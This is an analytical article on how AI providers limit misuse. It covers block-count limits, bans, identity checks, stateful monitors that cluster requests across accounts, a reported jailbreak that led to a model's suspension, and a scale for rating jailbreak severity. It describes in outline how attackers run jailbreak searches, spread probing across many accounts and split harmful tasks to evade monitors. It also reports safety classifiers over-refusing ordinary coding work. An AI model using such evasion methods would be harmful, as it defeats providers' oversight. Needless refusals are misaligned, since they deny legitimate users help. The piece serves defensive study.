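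A limit on blocked requests is better targeted, because most honest customers rarely trigger a block. If an account has to wait after five blocks in an hour, it can collect at most 120 a day, and a search that involves 300,000 blocks would take one account nearly seven years. The honest customers who reach the limit will mostly be biologists and security specialists, whose ordinary work looks most like misuse. Attackers can weaken this limit too by using extra accounts.

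### Warnings and bans

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical provider might respond to repeated suspicious requests. The provider first suspends the account temporarily, then warns the user, then bans them. In the worst cases, a person reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. These steps give an honest customer a chance to explain or stop, but they also let an attacker know roughly how close the account is to a ban.

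Published figures give only a rough idea of how often providers ban users by mistake. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans (Anthropic, 2025). In the second half of 2025, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. The campaign site No AI Lockout, using Anthropic's data, puts the total number of bans in that period at 1.45 million. In both periods, Anthropic overturned slightly more than one ban in a thousand. The true share of mistaken bans is probably higher, since some people never appeal and Anthropic judges the appeals itself.

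Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million account bans for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the previous half-year's total. The increase doesn't necessarily reflect an equal rise in attacks, because Anthropic can also ban accounts for signing up from an unsupported country, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

Bans are awkward to test because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues suggest splitting the test in two. In the main test, the provider leaves accounts open but tells red-teamers whenever it would have banned an account, and adds a time penalty to their score. A separate team measures the penalty by timing how long it takes to get a working replacement account. If a replacement takes two hours and a red-teamer would have lost 20 accounts, the provider adds 40 hours to the time the jailbreak took.

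### How many accounts a search needs

Suppose an attacker's search triggers 300,000 blocks before it succeeds, and the provider bans each account at its 50th block. The attacker then needs 300,000 ÷ 50 = 6,000 accounts. Halving the threshold doubles the number of accounts needed but also bans more honest customers.

The table assumes 10 million honest customers, a cost of $2 per fraudulent account, and a share of honest customers who reach each threshold in a year. That share falls quickly as the threshold rises, because few honest people collect hundreds of blocks.

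| Ban after | Accounts the attacker needs | Cost to the attacker | Honest customers banned | Honest customers as a share of all these bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 blocks | 30,000 | $60,000 | 50,000 (0.5%) | 63% |
| 50 blocks | 6,000 | $12,000 | 5,000 (0.05%) | 45% |
| 100 blocks | 3,000 | $6,000 | 2,000 (0.02%) | 40% |
| 500 blocks | 600 | $1,200 | 100 (0.001%) | 14% |

A provider can also start from the number of honest customers it is willing to ban. If it will accept 2,000 (0.02%), the strictest threshold it can choose from the table is 100 blocks, and the attacker needs 3,000 accounts. If the classifier raised fewer false alarms, so that only 0.02% of honest customers ever reached 50 blocks, the provider could lower the threshold to 50 without banning more of them, and the attacker would need 6,000 accounts. Reducing false alarms therefore increases the number of accounts the attacker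 needs, even if the classifier catches no more harmful requests.

How often the provider resets its count of blocked requests also matters. A biologist who sends 300 harmless requests a month and has 5% of them blocked would accumulate 15 blocks a month. With a threshold of 50, they would lose their account in the fourth month if the count never reset, but would never come near the threshold if it reset monthly. A monthly reset also helps a patient attacker, who could stay just under the threshold and finish the search in a year with about 510 accounts.

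An experiment by Chen and colleagues gave a result close to the example. They attacked an image classifier guarded by a detector that looked for runs of similar queries, and assumed that the attacker would lose an account with each detection. One standard attack needed 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 detections. A more efficient one needed 14,720 queries and set off 288. An attack adapted to the detector set off only 97, but it succeeded 76% of the time instead of always. The number of accounts an attacker needs therefore depends at least as much on the efficiency of the search as on the ban rule, and a provider that expects an attacker to need about 6,000 accounts may face one who needs far fewer.

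An organised group can also obtain thousands of accounts. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic on the resellers that supply labs copying its models: "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place." At a threshold of 50 blocks per account, the network mentioned earlier, with more than 20,000 accounts open at once, could incur a million blocks, enough for three such searches. According to Anthropic, these networks spread their traffic across its own API and other companies' cloud platforms. A provider that counts blocks separately on each platform will therefore undercount them.

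### Identity checks and trusted access

Identity checks make each account more expensive. Clymer and colleagues define a novice attacker as someone with little experience of the subject and less than $30,000 to spend. At $2 each, 6,000 accounts cost $12,000, which the novice can afford. Suppose instead that every account requires an official identity document, and that a usable stolen or borrowed identity costs $50 (also an invented figure). The same 6,000 accounts then cost $300,000. A budget of $30,000 buys 600 accounts, which allow 30,000 blocks in total at a threshold of 50 per account. Repeated attempts to pass the check may also attract suspicion.

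In 2026, Anthropic began introducing identity checks for a few uses, according to the copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. Limiting the checks to certain capabilities spares most customers. Checking everyone would exclude people without suitable documents and deter those with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents or employees asking about wrongdoing at work. Identity checks also leave the provider or a contractor holding copies of documents that thieves would want.

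Identity checks do little against people who use stolen API keys, as the hacktivist did, or who reach the model through a reseller.

In a trusted-access programme, the provider verifies, for example, a virologist's identity and employer, then gives them a less restrictive classifier. The virologist gets fewer false blocks, and the provider can be stricter with everyone else, since fewer of the remaining customers have an honest reason to trigger the biology classifier repeatedly. But the provider has to decide whom to trust, and a researcher at a well-known university will probably find it easier to join than one at a small institute abroad. A trusted account is also more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one, so the provider has reason to watch these accounts closely while restricting them less.

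### Telling the user less

Leaving the policy label off a block, or making every refusal look alike as McKenzie and colleagues recommend, reduces what an attacker learns, but it also makes work harder for outside researchers and developers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) complain that they often can't tell whether a filter caught the request, the model declined it or the app cut off the answer.

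Even when these details are hidden, an attacker can still see whether a request got through. Boundary Point Jailbreaking needed only that feedback. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps in a different attack, in which the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that are each acceptable and combines the answers. An attacker who followed a fixed plan completed 47.2% of the tasks, while one who learned from which requests the service allowed or blocked completed 99.4%.

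A provider could hide even this bit by quietly giving a worse answer, as Anthropic did at first with some requests to Fable 5, but honest customers would then be paying for degraded answers with no way to tell.

The provider can also delay the ban so that the attacker can't tell which request caused it. Chen and colleagues analysed this option, and estimate that an attacker who wants to learn how the detector works can get about 5.6 bits of information from each account that the provider closes immediately. If the provider instead closes accounts only when their total number of queries reaches a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), and nobody sends more than 2²⁰ queries (about a million), there are only 21 points at which an account can close. Each closure then reveals at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. However, the attacker may get up to twice as many queries from each account, and so may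 need only half as many accounts. That trade-off seems poor for most services, although closing accounts at more closely spaced points would allow fewer extra queries.

### Randomised responses

If the provider sometimes reverses the classifier's decision at random, each reply becomes less reliable and the attacker needs more of them. The slowdown is easy to estimate. If a fraction q of the decisions are wrong at random, each reply carries at most

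1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits of information. At q = 10% this is 0.53 bits, so the search needs roughly twice as many requests, but the provider now blocks one harmless request in ten and lets through one in ten that it should have blocked. At q = 1% each reply still carries 0.92 bits, and the search needs only about 9% more requests. An amount of noise that customers would tolerate therefore barely slows the attacker. The provider could add noise only to borderline decisions, which would annoy fewer people, but the effect would still be a delay.

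Some defences protect image classifiers from repeated probing by distorting their confidence scores, but Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) point out in *Dashed Line Defense* that this makes no difference when the attacker sees only the final decision. That is normally all that a hosted model's safety classifier reveals. When scores are visible, an attacker can follow small changes in them towards a mistake. These defences distort the scores but leave the labels alone, so ordinary users still get the right answer. *Dashed Line Defense* showed that attackers could adapt to an earlier defence of this kind and cut the classifier's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%, though the paper's own version held up better.

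### Reading the logs afterwards

A provider can also look for attacks after they happen. Reviewers, or models working for them, search stored conversations for patterns that no single request would reveal. This search can be slow and thorough because no customer is waiting for an answer. In one case, hackers used Claude Code to target about thirty organisations, and their own program split the work into small tasks that looked like routine security maintenance. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reconstructed the operation from separate sessions.

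By the time a provider reviews past traffic, the attacker already has the answers. If a single answer is dangerous, a review a week later is too late. Later review is more useful against a long search, because the provider may spot the search before it succeeds, or can at least repair the weakness before the attacker has made much use of it. The Chinese lab MiniMax was still collecting answers to copy Anthropic's models when Anthropic detected its campaign. MiniMax moved quickly, though, redirecting nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

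### Judging a request by what came before

Cross-request monitoring tries to do the same job while the attack is under way. The classifiers described so far are mostly stateless, meaning that they decide from the current request alone. Write x for a request and let the classifier's output be 1 for "block" and 0 for "allow". A stateless classifier is then a function

C(x)

and a stateful one is a function

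C(x, S)

where S is a record of what came before. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, add a rule U that updates the record after each request, so that Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, xₜ), starting from an empty record. A ban after 50 blocks is a very simple case, in which S is the number of blocks on the account. A richer record lets the provider treat the thousandth variation on a prompt differently from the first, even if both look harmless alone.

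Chen and colleagues introduced the idea in 2019 to protect image classifiers. Attackers who want a classifier to mislabel a picture typically send thousands of slightly altered copies of it. The detector turns each image into a short list of numbers, which is similar for similar-looking images. It then compares that list with those from the same user's earlier queries and reports an attack if the average distance to the 50 nearest lists is too small. The researchers set the cut-off so that 0.1% of ordinary images would raise a false alarm, and noted that a real service might need a lower rate.

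The detector can't detect attacks prepared on a surrogate model, because the attacker doesn't send a series of similar queries to the hosted model. Chen and colleagues proposed combining the detector with a separate defence against such attacks.

Attackers have also repeatedly found ways around these detectors. By 2023 researchers had broken the early ones, and the developers of several newer designs then claimed that no attack succeeded against them. Ali, Azad and colleagues tested three of these in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* and found weaknesses in all of them. Their attack on the strongest detector succeeded on 39% of images, given 22 fresh starts and the limit on alterations that the detector's developers had used. Under a looser limit, it succeeded on 75.5%. Adding random changes to the images before the classifier read them reduced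 attack success by up to 26.5%, so randomisation may be more useful alongside a detector than alone.

### Why language is harder

Comparing the meanings of prompts is harder than comparing images. Two nearly identical photographs are similar by almost any sensible measure, but two prompts can ask for the same thing without sharing a word, and changing a word or two can reverse what a prompt asks for.

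Similarity between requests is also weaker evidence of an attack on a language model than on an image classifier. Few honest users send an image classifier thousands of near-copies of one photograph, but honest users often send language models similar requests. A biology class may ask the same homework question 200 times in an evening, and a company that sorts customer complaints may send the same instructions with every complaint. After finding a group of similar requests, the monitor therefore still has to check whether the group is harmful.

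Chen and colleagues kept a separate history for each user, but an attacker on a hosted model can spread the probing over many accounts. The record therefore has to cover all users' traffic, and the monitor has to search it before the model replies.

Brown and colleagues built a monitor for this setting. A small model first gives each conversation a suspicion score. The system then clusters the conversation with others of similar meaning, regardless of account. Once a cluster contains enough moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one attack. The system compares each new conversation with a summary of each cluster, which is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The monitor added negligible delay to about 99% of the simulated traffic.

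Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that considers conversations together on hacking tasks that an AI agent had split among several accounts and hidden in ordinary traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 75% at a similar false-alarm rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the first monitor caught 65.8% and the second 55%, at a false-alarm rate of 1.47%. The advantage is modest, and the researchers report that it narrows as harmless traffic grows very large.

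The monitor also helped against jailbreaks, although it was not designed for that. Six red-teamers who knew exactly how it worked attacked it for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. People trying to jailbreak the model tended to reuse variants of the same prompt, even after switching IDs, and the monitor flagged them more often as the related attempts accumulated. Sabolić and colleagues report that clustering-based monitors cut the success rate of Boundary Point Jailbreaking from 77% to 0% and of PAIR from 80% to 9%, but that attackers who adapted to the monitors succeeded again.

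False alarms are the main harm to honest users. In Sabolić and colleagues' tests, the stateful monitor blocked 3.5% of harmless traffic, ten times as much as the stateless classifier on its own. They had not tuned it to lower this figure, and a provider could probably do better. But attacks are much rarer in practice than in these tests. If one conversation in 100,000 belongs to an attack and the monitor wrongly flags 1.47% of the rest, it raises about 1,470 false alarms for each harmful conversation. A provider should therefore look more closely at flagged conversations and should not ban people because of a flag alone.

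### When the provider can't connect the accounts

Clustering connects accounts by what they ask, but Sun and colleagues examined a case where that isn't enough. Their attacker splits a task into harmless-looking pieces, sends each from an identity that the provider can't connect to the others, and combines the answers elsewhere. If three accounts each ask for one piece, the provider sees exactly the same requests whether one person controls all three or they belong to three strangers, so it can't distinguish the two cases by any analysis of the requests.

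The provider may still be able to limit misuse if honest customers are easy to recognise. When most honest requests for a particular kind of help come from long-standing accounts, a request from a new account stands out, and the provider can be stricter with it. When honest requests also come from new accounts, the provider can't block the attacker without blocking honest customers too. Sun and colleagues prove that even when honest customers are easy to recognise, the defence fails once the attacker can retry and learn from what gets through.

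One study tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same kinds of help. Each policy was allowed to block at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits.

Detecting a split-up task is harder than detecting a jailbreak search, because each piece of the task is acceptable on its own, whereas a search produces many blocked requests, a lot of them alike. Sun and colleagues argue that a monitor needs some evidence from outside the requests, such as a reliable link between identities, or else a cost for opening new ones. This probably applies to jailbreak searches too. An identity check may therefore make the monitor more effective, even if it seems to do little against an attacker rich enough to buy accounts.

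### Privacy and stored data

Every stateful defence has to store something about past requests, and nearly all of it concerns people who have done nothing wrong. The amount of storage is manageable, since one of the image detectors that Ali and colleagues tested would need about 95 GB to store 100 queries from each of a million users. The bigger concern is who might read the data, because people ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles.

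A provider can store less than the full text. Chen and colleagues kept the short list of numbers for each image and discarded the image, partly for privacy. But a language model that judges whether a group of prompts forms an attack needs to read the prompts. Brown and colleagues' monitor therefore keeps the suspicious conversations from each cluster. This exposes fewer people than keeping everything, but they are the people whose questions were the most sensitive.

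Deleting query records sooner protects privacy but makes it easier for patient attackers to avoid detection. Chen and colleagues calculated that an attacker avoiding detection entirely would need over a year to attack one image if their detector kept each query for 100 hours, but about four days if it kept each query for one hour. One of the newer image detectors clears its records every 24 hours, and Ali and colleagues warn that a persistent attacker could exploit such resets.

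Stored conversations can also end up with governments. US agencies can ask Anthropic to preserve a user's data for 90 days while they seek the authority to obtain it, and national security orders can require the company to hand over the content of conversations. For 2024 the company reported between 0 and 99 such orders, directives and letters, the narrowest range it gives. Zero data retention protects business customers from this, but a monitor can't compare requests that the provider hasn't kept. The biology platform that Anthropic banned in 2026 had used this arrangement to hide its traffic. As a compromise, providers could offer zero retention only to customers whose identity and purpose they have checked.

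### Honest researchers

A researcher testing safeguards looks much like an attacker in the logs, because both send many harmful requests, vary them and keep going after a block. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who lost their accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. The problem persists, as when OpenAI suspended Limbach and colleagues, who had a research grant from the company. A ban also ends a researcher's other work with the model, so some researchers choose safer topics or share their findings only with friends, and the public learns less about the most serious weaknesses.

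Longpre and colleagues propose a safe harbour for people who do research in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing what they find. Companies would promise not to sue these researchers (the legal part) and not to suspend their accounts (the technical part). To stop attackers from calling themselves researchers, a company could let universities or nonprofit organisations decide who qualifies, which would also make it harder for the company to favour friendly researchers. Failing that, it could at least give suspended researchers a clear explanation and a proper appeal.

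Progress has been mostly on the legal part. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs vulnerability reporting programmes for other firms, published a standard agreement under which organisations authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems and protect the testers legally. CyberScoop reports that the agreement covers AI safety research as well as conventional security, and builds on a four-year-old US Justice Department policy of not prosecuting good-faith security researchers. But a promise not to sue doesn't stop an automated system from closing a tester's account, so the organisation also has to set its monitoring system to leave testers' accounts open.

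Such an exemption carries some risk, because someone who steals an approved account could run a long search undisturbed. The provider can reduce the risk by capping the number of requests, keeping full logs and limiting the exemption to the dates and subjects of the study. It can also keep recording when it would have banned the account, as in Clymer and colleagues' test. The researcher can then keep working and report how many accounts a real attacker would have lost.

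## Rating a jailbreak and repairing the service

If a researcher whose account stays open reports a jailbreak, the provider has to decide how serious it is, what to restrict while engineers work on it, and how to tell whether the repair worked. The industry had no agreed way of making these decisions in June 2026, when a dispute over one reported jailbreak took two of Anthropic's models offline for nearly three weeks.

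### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable was for general use, but Mythos has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work, through Project Glasswing.

Testers from the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic had spent the preceding weeks trying to break Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports thousands of hours of testing in total, while CyberScoop reports 1,000. The testers found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were possible and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually.

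On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government then gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw it, citing a national security threat without giving details.

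A letter that arrived at 5:21 that afternoon imposed export controls barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives the fullest public account of what Amazon had found. Katie Moussouris, the firm's chief executive, had read Amazon's report because Anthropic asked for her opinion of it. Amazon's researchers collected open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and wrote some new code with deliberate flaws. Fable refused to review this code for security problems but repaired it when asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

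Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The two accounts may describe the same kind of output, since a script that tests a repair often does so by trying the attack.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to take steps to limit abuse of Fable's hacking abilities. The company also promised to give government testers early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, and to notify officials of significant jailbreaks.

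### The argument over Amazon's report

The government had reason to worry about the model behind the safeguards. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks UK AISI uses to test hacking ability. If simply changing a request could unlock that ability in Fable, anyone with an account could use it. CyberScoop reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that such jailbreaks were imminent. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access, but had dismissed the finding as isolated.

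Some versions of the government's case claim more than the evidence supports. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* says that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Axios says only that the other companies called officials, which doesn't mean each had found a jailbreak. Anthropic understood that the government had received just one jailbreak.

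Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed nothing special. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this argument in several calls with senior officials. The company later retested Amazon's examples on other models. Models including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

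Most outside experts who spoke publicly took Anthropic's side. Moussouris argued that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, so any repair that removed the behaviour would make the model worse at defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Anthropic had chosen Moussouris as a reviewer, though Willison (2026) quotes a report in The Atlantic in which she says the company isn't paying her.

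The letter is weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests, because Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories hadn't read Amazon's report. The letter's claim that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws also conflicts with Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model. The signatures are good evidence of how much defenders value these models, but weak evidence of what the jailbreak could unblock.

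Anthropic's retests have a similar limit. They show that Amazon's particular results were not dangerous, since an attacker could have got them elsewhere, but not what the same technique would have done with harder code. A test that every model can pass can't reveal whether one of them is capable of more. A better test would use code with vulnerabilities that Mythos finds and other models miss. If Fable found most of them when someone used Amazon's technique, the officials' fear was justified. If it found no more than Opus 4.8, Anthropic was right to call the bypass minor.

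Whether the safeguard failed is a separate question from whether the failure mattered. After Fable returned, Anthropic published a list that divides cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid, which Fable should always block.
- High-risk work that professionals also do, such as writing exploits or finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. Fable should block this too, until Anthropic has better ways to identify trusted users.
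- Low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Fable allows much of this but blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.
- Benign work, such as fixing simple or already known flaws, which Fable should allow.

Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained belongs in the last two groups. The exploit demonstration is harder to excuse because, according to the list, Fable's safeguards block the automatic generation of exploits. By that standard the safeguard failed at least once, even if Haiku 4.5 could also write the exploit.

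### Four scores and a severity level

Security teams rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* considers whether jailbreaks need an equivalent. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of such a scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes.

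| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many kinds of target or attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
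| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

Capability gain concerns hacking skill, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models, so a jailbreak can be trivial to use and still give an attacker nothing new. Capability gain is also lower if the model gives many wrong answers and only an expert could pick out the right ones.

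The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if no repair is possible soon, if the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with another, or if it has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

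Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a logging component that a huge number of Java programs used. If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, capability gain would have been high and the jailbreak severe. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so if somebody did the same thing today, capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. The rating changes because other tools have improved, even though the model behaves identically. A rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the assessor used for comparison.

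The example also shows why assessors need the power to raise a level using their own judgement. A technique that could find only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth. If it had taken months to develop and its discoverer had told only the provider, it would also score zero for discoverability. The sum could then be modest even though the jailbreak had revealed one of the most serious software flaws of the decade.

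Adding the scores can also hide differences that matter for the response. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, and consider two invented jailbreaks:

| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret technique that greatly helps experts with many attacks | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Public trick that helps a little with a few tasks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

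Both get the same provisional level. But the secret technique would become far more dangerous if it leaked, so the provider should repair the service before that happens. The public trick is already about as dangerous as it will get. A report should give all four scores as well as the level, so readers can see which kind of problem it describes.

### Who decides what counts as a gain

The scale wouldn't have settled the dispute over Fable, because the two sides disagreed about capability gain, and a technique that adds no capability is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other axes. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing new, so it rates CJS-0 even though it was very easy to use and soon made the news. Fox Business's account is that it gave access to Mythos's full abilities, which would put it near the top of the scale.

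The provider is best placed to measure a jailbreak's severity, because its staff can run the model with and without safeguards, but it also has the strongest interest in a low score. Government testers could repeat the measurement, now that Anthropic has promised them early access to some models and their safeguards. A sensible rule would have the provider and an outside assessor score each serious jailbreak separately and publish both results. They would also need to agree on what "the same capability" means. If Fable finds a flaw in one try for $2, and a weaker model finds it in one try out of 50 at $2 each, both models can find it, but an attacker who wants to search 1,000 programs would still much prefer Fable.

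Comparison with other models can also become circular. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes a jailbreak called Inception that worked with almost the same wording on eight companies' services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If each company compared its jailbroken model with the other seven jailbroken models, each could report that the attacker had gained nothing. Assessors should therefore exclude any ability that another service provides only when jailbroken.

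0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* treats reach across companies in the opposite way. 0DIN scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10, with each input running from 0 to 1:

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors affected, BM is the share of tested models affected, RT measures how many subjects the technique can unblock, and FD reflects how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak that works on every tested vendor and model gets at least 4 points, whatever it unblocks. The formula identifies industry-wide weaknesses, but it doesn't account for whether a search engine would have given the same answer. The CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates reports of software flaws, called Inception and a similar jailbreak low in severity on their own, despite their reach.

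A broader objection is that the baseline can only rise. When one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, every other company's jailbreaks score lower from then on, although the world has become more dangerous. Under CVSS, by contrast, a software flaw's base score doesn't fall when another product turns out to have a similar flaw. In defence of Anthropic's approach, blocking a request on one service does little good if attackers can send it to another, and it deprives defenders of a useful tool. That is a good reason for a provider to work on other jailbreaks first, but not for a government to conclude that the overall risk is acceptable. A government using the scale would also need to track what all the available models can do.

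### Whether a provider can promise zero jailbreaks

Anthropic objected to the order partly because of the standard it seemed to set. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak is enough to justify recalling a model, no leading developer could release a model, because every safeguard now in use has jailbreaks of that kind.

The evidence in earlier sections supports Anthropic on the technical point. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested by December 2025. Testing also can't show that the success rate is zero. If 300,000 independent harmful requests all fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 100,000 on the success rate. Customers who sent a million such requests a day could still succeed up to ten times. A provider could get closer to zero by blocking the whole subject, but for cybersecurity that would mean refusing to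 fix bugs.

A government doesn't have to accept whatever a company releases just because perfect safeguards are impossible. If a single successful jailbreak could cause a disaster, that impossibility might be a reason not to offer the model to the public at all. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration first. A person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Senator Mark Warner called for something similar, according to CyberScoop.

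Such a law would need a standard that a provider can meet and a tester can check. The standard could limit how severe a jailbreak a skilled team can find within a stated budget, and how long the provider can take to detect and repair one. Under that standard, Amazon's report would have led to a rating and a deadline, and a high rating or a missed deadline would have led to suspension. Anthropic says it received 90 minutes, which would have been too short for anyone to test the technique on harder code.

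### What the new classifier repaired

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that recognises the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may contain some information but not enough to help an attacker.

This is a static result for one technique. Even for that technique, if misses were random, a miss rate of 1% would give an attacker who sent the request 69 times an even chance of at least one miss. Researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also examined the safeguards and, Anthropic reports, found them "extraordinarily strong". That verdict covers both the new safeguards and the old ones, which Amazon had got past, so it isn't evidence that the new ones are better.

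After the repair, blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which passed Anthropic's retests of Amazon's examples, so someone who repeats Amazon's experiment may get much the same help from Opus. The new classifier improves security only if the technique could have drawn out abilities that Fable has and Opus lacks. Anthropic says the technique did not do this, in which case the repair added little protection beyond a wider safety margin.

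Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris writes that these false refusals leave the organisations that most need AI's help more exposed, and that most of those organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris gives figures, so the extent of the effect on honest users remains unknown.

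As an invented example, suppose customers send 10 million coding requests a day and the new classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.2% of them, or 20,000. If 200 requests a day use Amazon's technique and the classifier stops 198, it blocks about 100 legitimate requests for each use of the technique it stops. That might be worthwhile if the technique gave access to Mythos's full abilities, but it would be hard to justify for something that Haiku can do.

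To find out whether variants of the jailbreak also fail, the provider would have to freeze the new classifier and run several tests on it, repeating most of them on the old classifier.

| Test | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Amazon's original requests | Whether the repair does what its makers intended |
| Variants that outsiders write before they see how the new classifier responds | How far the repair extends beyond the original wording |
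| A fresh attack by skilled people who know exactly what the repair blocks | Whether finding another way through has become harder |
| Successful techniques applied to flaws that only Mythos-class models can find | Whether a success gives attackers anything new |
| Ordinary coding and debugging requests, chosen by working defenders | How many more honest requests the service refuses |

Suppose outsiders write 60 distinct variants and the classifier blocks them all. By the rule of three, the success rate for variants of that kind is then below about 5%. That limit doesn't apply to the fresh attack, so testers should compare how long equally skilled teams need to get past the old and new classifiers. If the time rises from 5 hours to 60, the repair has made attacks take much more work. If it rises only to 6, Anthropic has mostly blocked one way of phrasing a request.

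A sample of 10,000 ordinary requests would be large enough to detect a rise in false refusals from 1% to 1.5%. The provider should report that rise next to the 99%.

### From report to disclosure

A provider that receives a report of a jailbreak should take six steps:

1. Reproduce it on the version of the service that the reporter used, and save the exact requests, answers and model identifiers.
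2. Rate it, with all four scores, the date and the tools used for comparison.
3. Contain it in proportion to the rating. The provider might watch for the technique in live traffic, tighten one classifier for a few days, or switch off a feature. Suspending the model is the last resort.
4. Patch the underlying weakness and not just the reported wording.
5. Retest with the old attack, fresh attacks and harmless requests.
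6. Disclose what happened to the reporter, to other affected companies and, once it is safe, to the public.

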